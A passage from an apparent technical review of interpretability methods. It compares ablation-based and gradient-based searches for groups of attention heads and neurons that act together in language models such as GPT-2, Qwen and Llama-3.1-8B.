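|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablations | C and D | 0.3 | C and D | 0.3 |
| Additive fit, half ablated | A and B | 0.5 | A and B | 0.5 |
| Fit with pair terms | A and B | 0.5 | A and C | 0.7 |

The additive fit finds the pair whose removal does the most damage. But it keeps both A and B, although one would be enough, because it cannot represent that they do the same job.

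Additive models can also lead to poor choices of which heads to remove. If A and B were jointly necessary, removing both would waste one of the two removals, because removing A and C would do more damage. The mistake would be hard to notice because removing A and B still causes a drop of 0.5. In general, a search can break a behaviour by finding just one complete blocking set, but to preserve the behaviour it must keep at least one member of every blocking set.

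The heads that Bair and colleagues found are necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, keeping those heads and ablating most of the others gave poor results.

For a related test in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen and colleagues had one copy of Qwen3-4B read a problem and pass its stored attention keys and values to a second copy, which wrote the answer. These keys and values form 288 groups, each serving four attention heads. Chen and colleagues used compressed sensing to estimate the effect of ablating each head and added up the estimates for each group. They then kept the highest-ranked groups and set the rest to zero.

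When the second copy also had access to the problem, keeping the ten highest-ranked groups gave 88.3% accuracy on GSM8K, and ten random groups gave 88.4%. With 50 groups, accuracy was 87.6% for the ranked choice and only 60.5% for the random one. The ranking therefore helped at 50 groups, but keeping more groups could reduce accuracy. When the second copy had no access to the problem, accuracy remained low even with 150 groups. It was 83.4% with 250 groups and 88.0% with all 288.

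So a ranking based on removal did not yield a small set that was sufficient by itself. Many of the fitted effects were zero or close to it, which made the order of the lower-ranked groups largely arbitrary, so a better ranking might yield one. The ranking also came from zeroing the outputs of heads in the first copy, whereas the test zeroed stored keys and values.

### When an additive model is enough

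Erramilli tested how well additive models predict the effects of new interventions and when they need pair terms. The first experiments used a small transformer trained on artificial random sequences. Each of its components is a combination of a layer and a position in the sequence, and there are only 32, few enough to patch every one for comparison.

Four of the components accounted for 98.4% of the sum of squared effects. A sparse fit to 12 queries, each altering several components, explained 93.5% of the variance in new measurements. A fit that did not assume sparsity needed 32 queries to do as well, as many as it takes to patch every component separately.

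With gradients, even fewer queries were enough. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) on new combinations, for two sizes of intervention.

| Size of intervention | Attribution patching | With one fitted factor | Sparse fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| 8 | 0.818 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

At the larger size, the model's response levels off, so the gradients predict effects that are too large. Multiplying all the estimates by one factor corrects most of this error but cannot change the order of the components. Eight queries were enough to find a factor that gave an R² of 0.948 there. But with only 32 components, this saves 24 queries over exact patching, and all the results come from a single trained model.

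In Erramilli's artificial system with known pairs, every method without pair terms explained less than half of the variance in new measurements. The gradients combined with 12 to 24 Hessian-vector products did as well as a sparse fit with pair terms that used 64 to 72 queries. The search could still identify the interacting pairs at noise levels four to five times higher than those at which its predictions of the response remained accurate.

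Whether a behaviour involves interactions can depend on how the researcher defines the components. Erramilli compiled a program into a transformer that detects the letter A followed by B. One of its internal variables records whether the sequence has occurred, and an additive model that includes this variable explains the result perfectly. If the components represent only "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", an additive model explains about half of the variance, and explaining the rest requires a pair term.

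### Pair terms in two language models

In GPT-2 small, Erramilli studied 13 heads of the indirect-object circuit: the three name movers, their eight backups and the two negative name movers. For one sentence template, ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.46, ablating the backups lowered it by 0.35, and ablating both groups lowered it by 1.87. Ablating the name movers first therefore raised the effect of ablating the backups from 0.35 to 1.41. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had found that most of the backups they tested individually hardly changed after the name movers were ablated. The backups may also compensate for each other, which would make each one look unimportant when tested alone, although the two experiments used different replacement activations.

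The name movers interacted even more strongly with the negative name movers than with the backups, with average interactions of 1.83 and 1.08 over eight kinds of sentence. Ablating the negative name movers raised the logit difference by 2.27 when the name movers were intact, but by only 0.44 when the name movers were also ablated. This makes sense because the negative name movers suppress a name that the name movers have already promoted, so they have little to suppress without them.

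Erramilli then measured 239 combinations of ablations among the 13 heads and tested how well different models predicted the results for combinations not used to fit them. The additive model used only the number of heads ablated in each group.

| Model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Additive | 75% |
| With name movers × backups | 77% |
| With name movers × negative name movers | 89% |
| With all three pairs of groups | 91% |

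The backup relationship is strong when both groups are completely ablated, but including it in the fit hardly improves the predictions because most combinations ablate only part of each group. An interaction may therefore look unimportant in a fit and still matter greatly in cases that the queries rarely produce.

This experiment used three groups of heads that earlier research had already identified, so it did not have to search for unknown groups. It had only three pairs of groups to compare. The results show interactions between groups, but not which individual heads are responsible.

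In Qwen-2.5-7B, after a few corrections, the additive model explained about 98% of the variance in how the network responded to new changes in its activations. Adding pair terms brought no detectable improvement, though the test could not rule out a small one. The two results do not show that larger models have fewer interactions, because the components and interventions also differed.

### Finding groups with gradients

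A very different search begins with gradients and uses ablation only to check the results. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, look for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses together on many different prompts. Unlike the head searches, this one does not begin with a chosen task. Its authors, most of whom work at Goodfire, proceed in four steps:

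1. For each of ten million prompts, they multiply every neuron's activation by its gradient to estimate its influence on the predicted next word. They record the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
2. They connect two neurons if both appear in these lists on the same prompts much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. An algorithm divides the resulting network into closely connected groups, which they call communities. They run it at six levels of detail and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
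4. They test the communities by ablation on another ten million prompts.

A community passes the test on a prompt if three conditions hold for some set of layers. First, ablating the community's neurons in those layers substantially changes the prediction. Second, ablating all the neurons in those layers, except a few that are influential on a large share of prompts, also changes it substantially. Third, keeping only the community and those few neurons in those layers largely preserves the prediction. The other layers and all the attention heads remain intact, so a community is sufficient only in a limited sense.

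At least one community passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, and a single community passed in 12 or more layers on 3.3%. Some of these passes would happen by chance. In a separate comparison that used one million prompts for discovery, the real communities covered 9.9% of test prompts, while groups with their neurons shuffled within each layer covered 2.9%.

One community makes the model continue "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. It has six neurons in six layers. Keeping only these and four generally influential neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, almost preserves the prediction. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers ablated except for the four. They used KL divergence to measure the change in the prediction:

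| Neurons removed from the community | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| none | 0.06 |
| any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| the two in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| the three in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| all six | 4.56 |

In this setting, a sweep of single ablations would miss all six neurons, but the gradient search found them, probably because they are already active. They seem to contribute to the same prediction at the same time, so their gradients may be small but not zero. The search also records the top five neurons in each layer, even when their estimates are small, and can combine weak evidence from many prompts. A backup component that becomes active only after another fails would be hard to find this way.

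The method does not show how the neurons in a community depend on each other. It would also connect neurons that affect the same prompts independently, or neurons that are jointly necessary. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raises the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, unlike the backup pattern in the "an" community. Distinguishing these cases required ablating many subsets of neurons, which was feasible because the communities had only six to nine neurons.

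Large communities are harder to test. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ablating five induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the ability to continue repeated text, depending on the model. Ablating a community of 443 heads in Pythia-2.8B destroyed 97.1% of it. But in GPT-Neo, ablating random heads from the same layers as its community also destroyed 97.1%, so that much damage does not by itself show that a community matters more than other heads in those layers. Shilov and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting the size of their communities and requiring each one to be able to preserve the prediction.

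The gradient search takes a lot of computation if the goal is to study one behaviour. Its first step requires ten million forward and backward passes, whereas a compressed-sensing search with 100 queries runs the model on 10,000 problems. But the gradient search finds thousands of groups. At just one of the six levels of detail, 5,281 communities passed the tests on at least ten new prompts. That is about 1,900 discovery prompts per community, not counting the ablation tests.

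These communities mostly control frequent and fairly simple behaviours. A language model that classified them assigned 42% to common phrases and only 4% to retrieval and computation. The search covers only the last position of each prompt, so it would miss a mechanism that relies on neurons at earlier positions. It also excludes attention heads. At each level of detail, it assigns every neuron to at most one community, which can split up groups that share a neuron.
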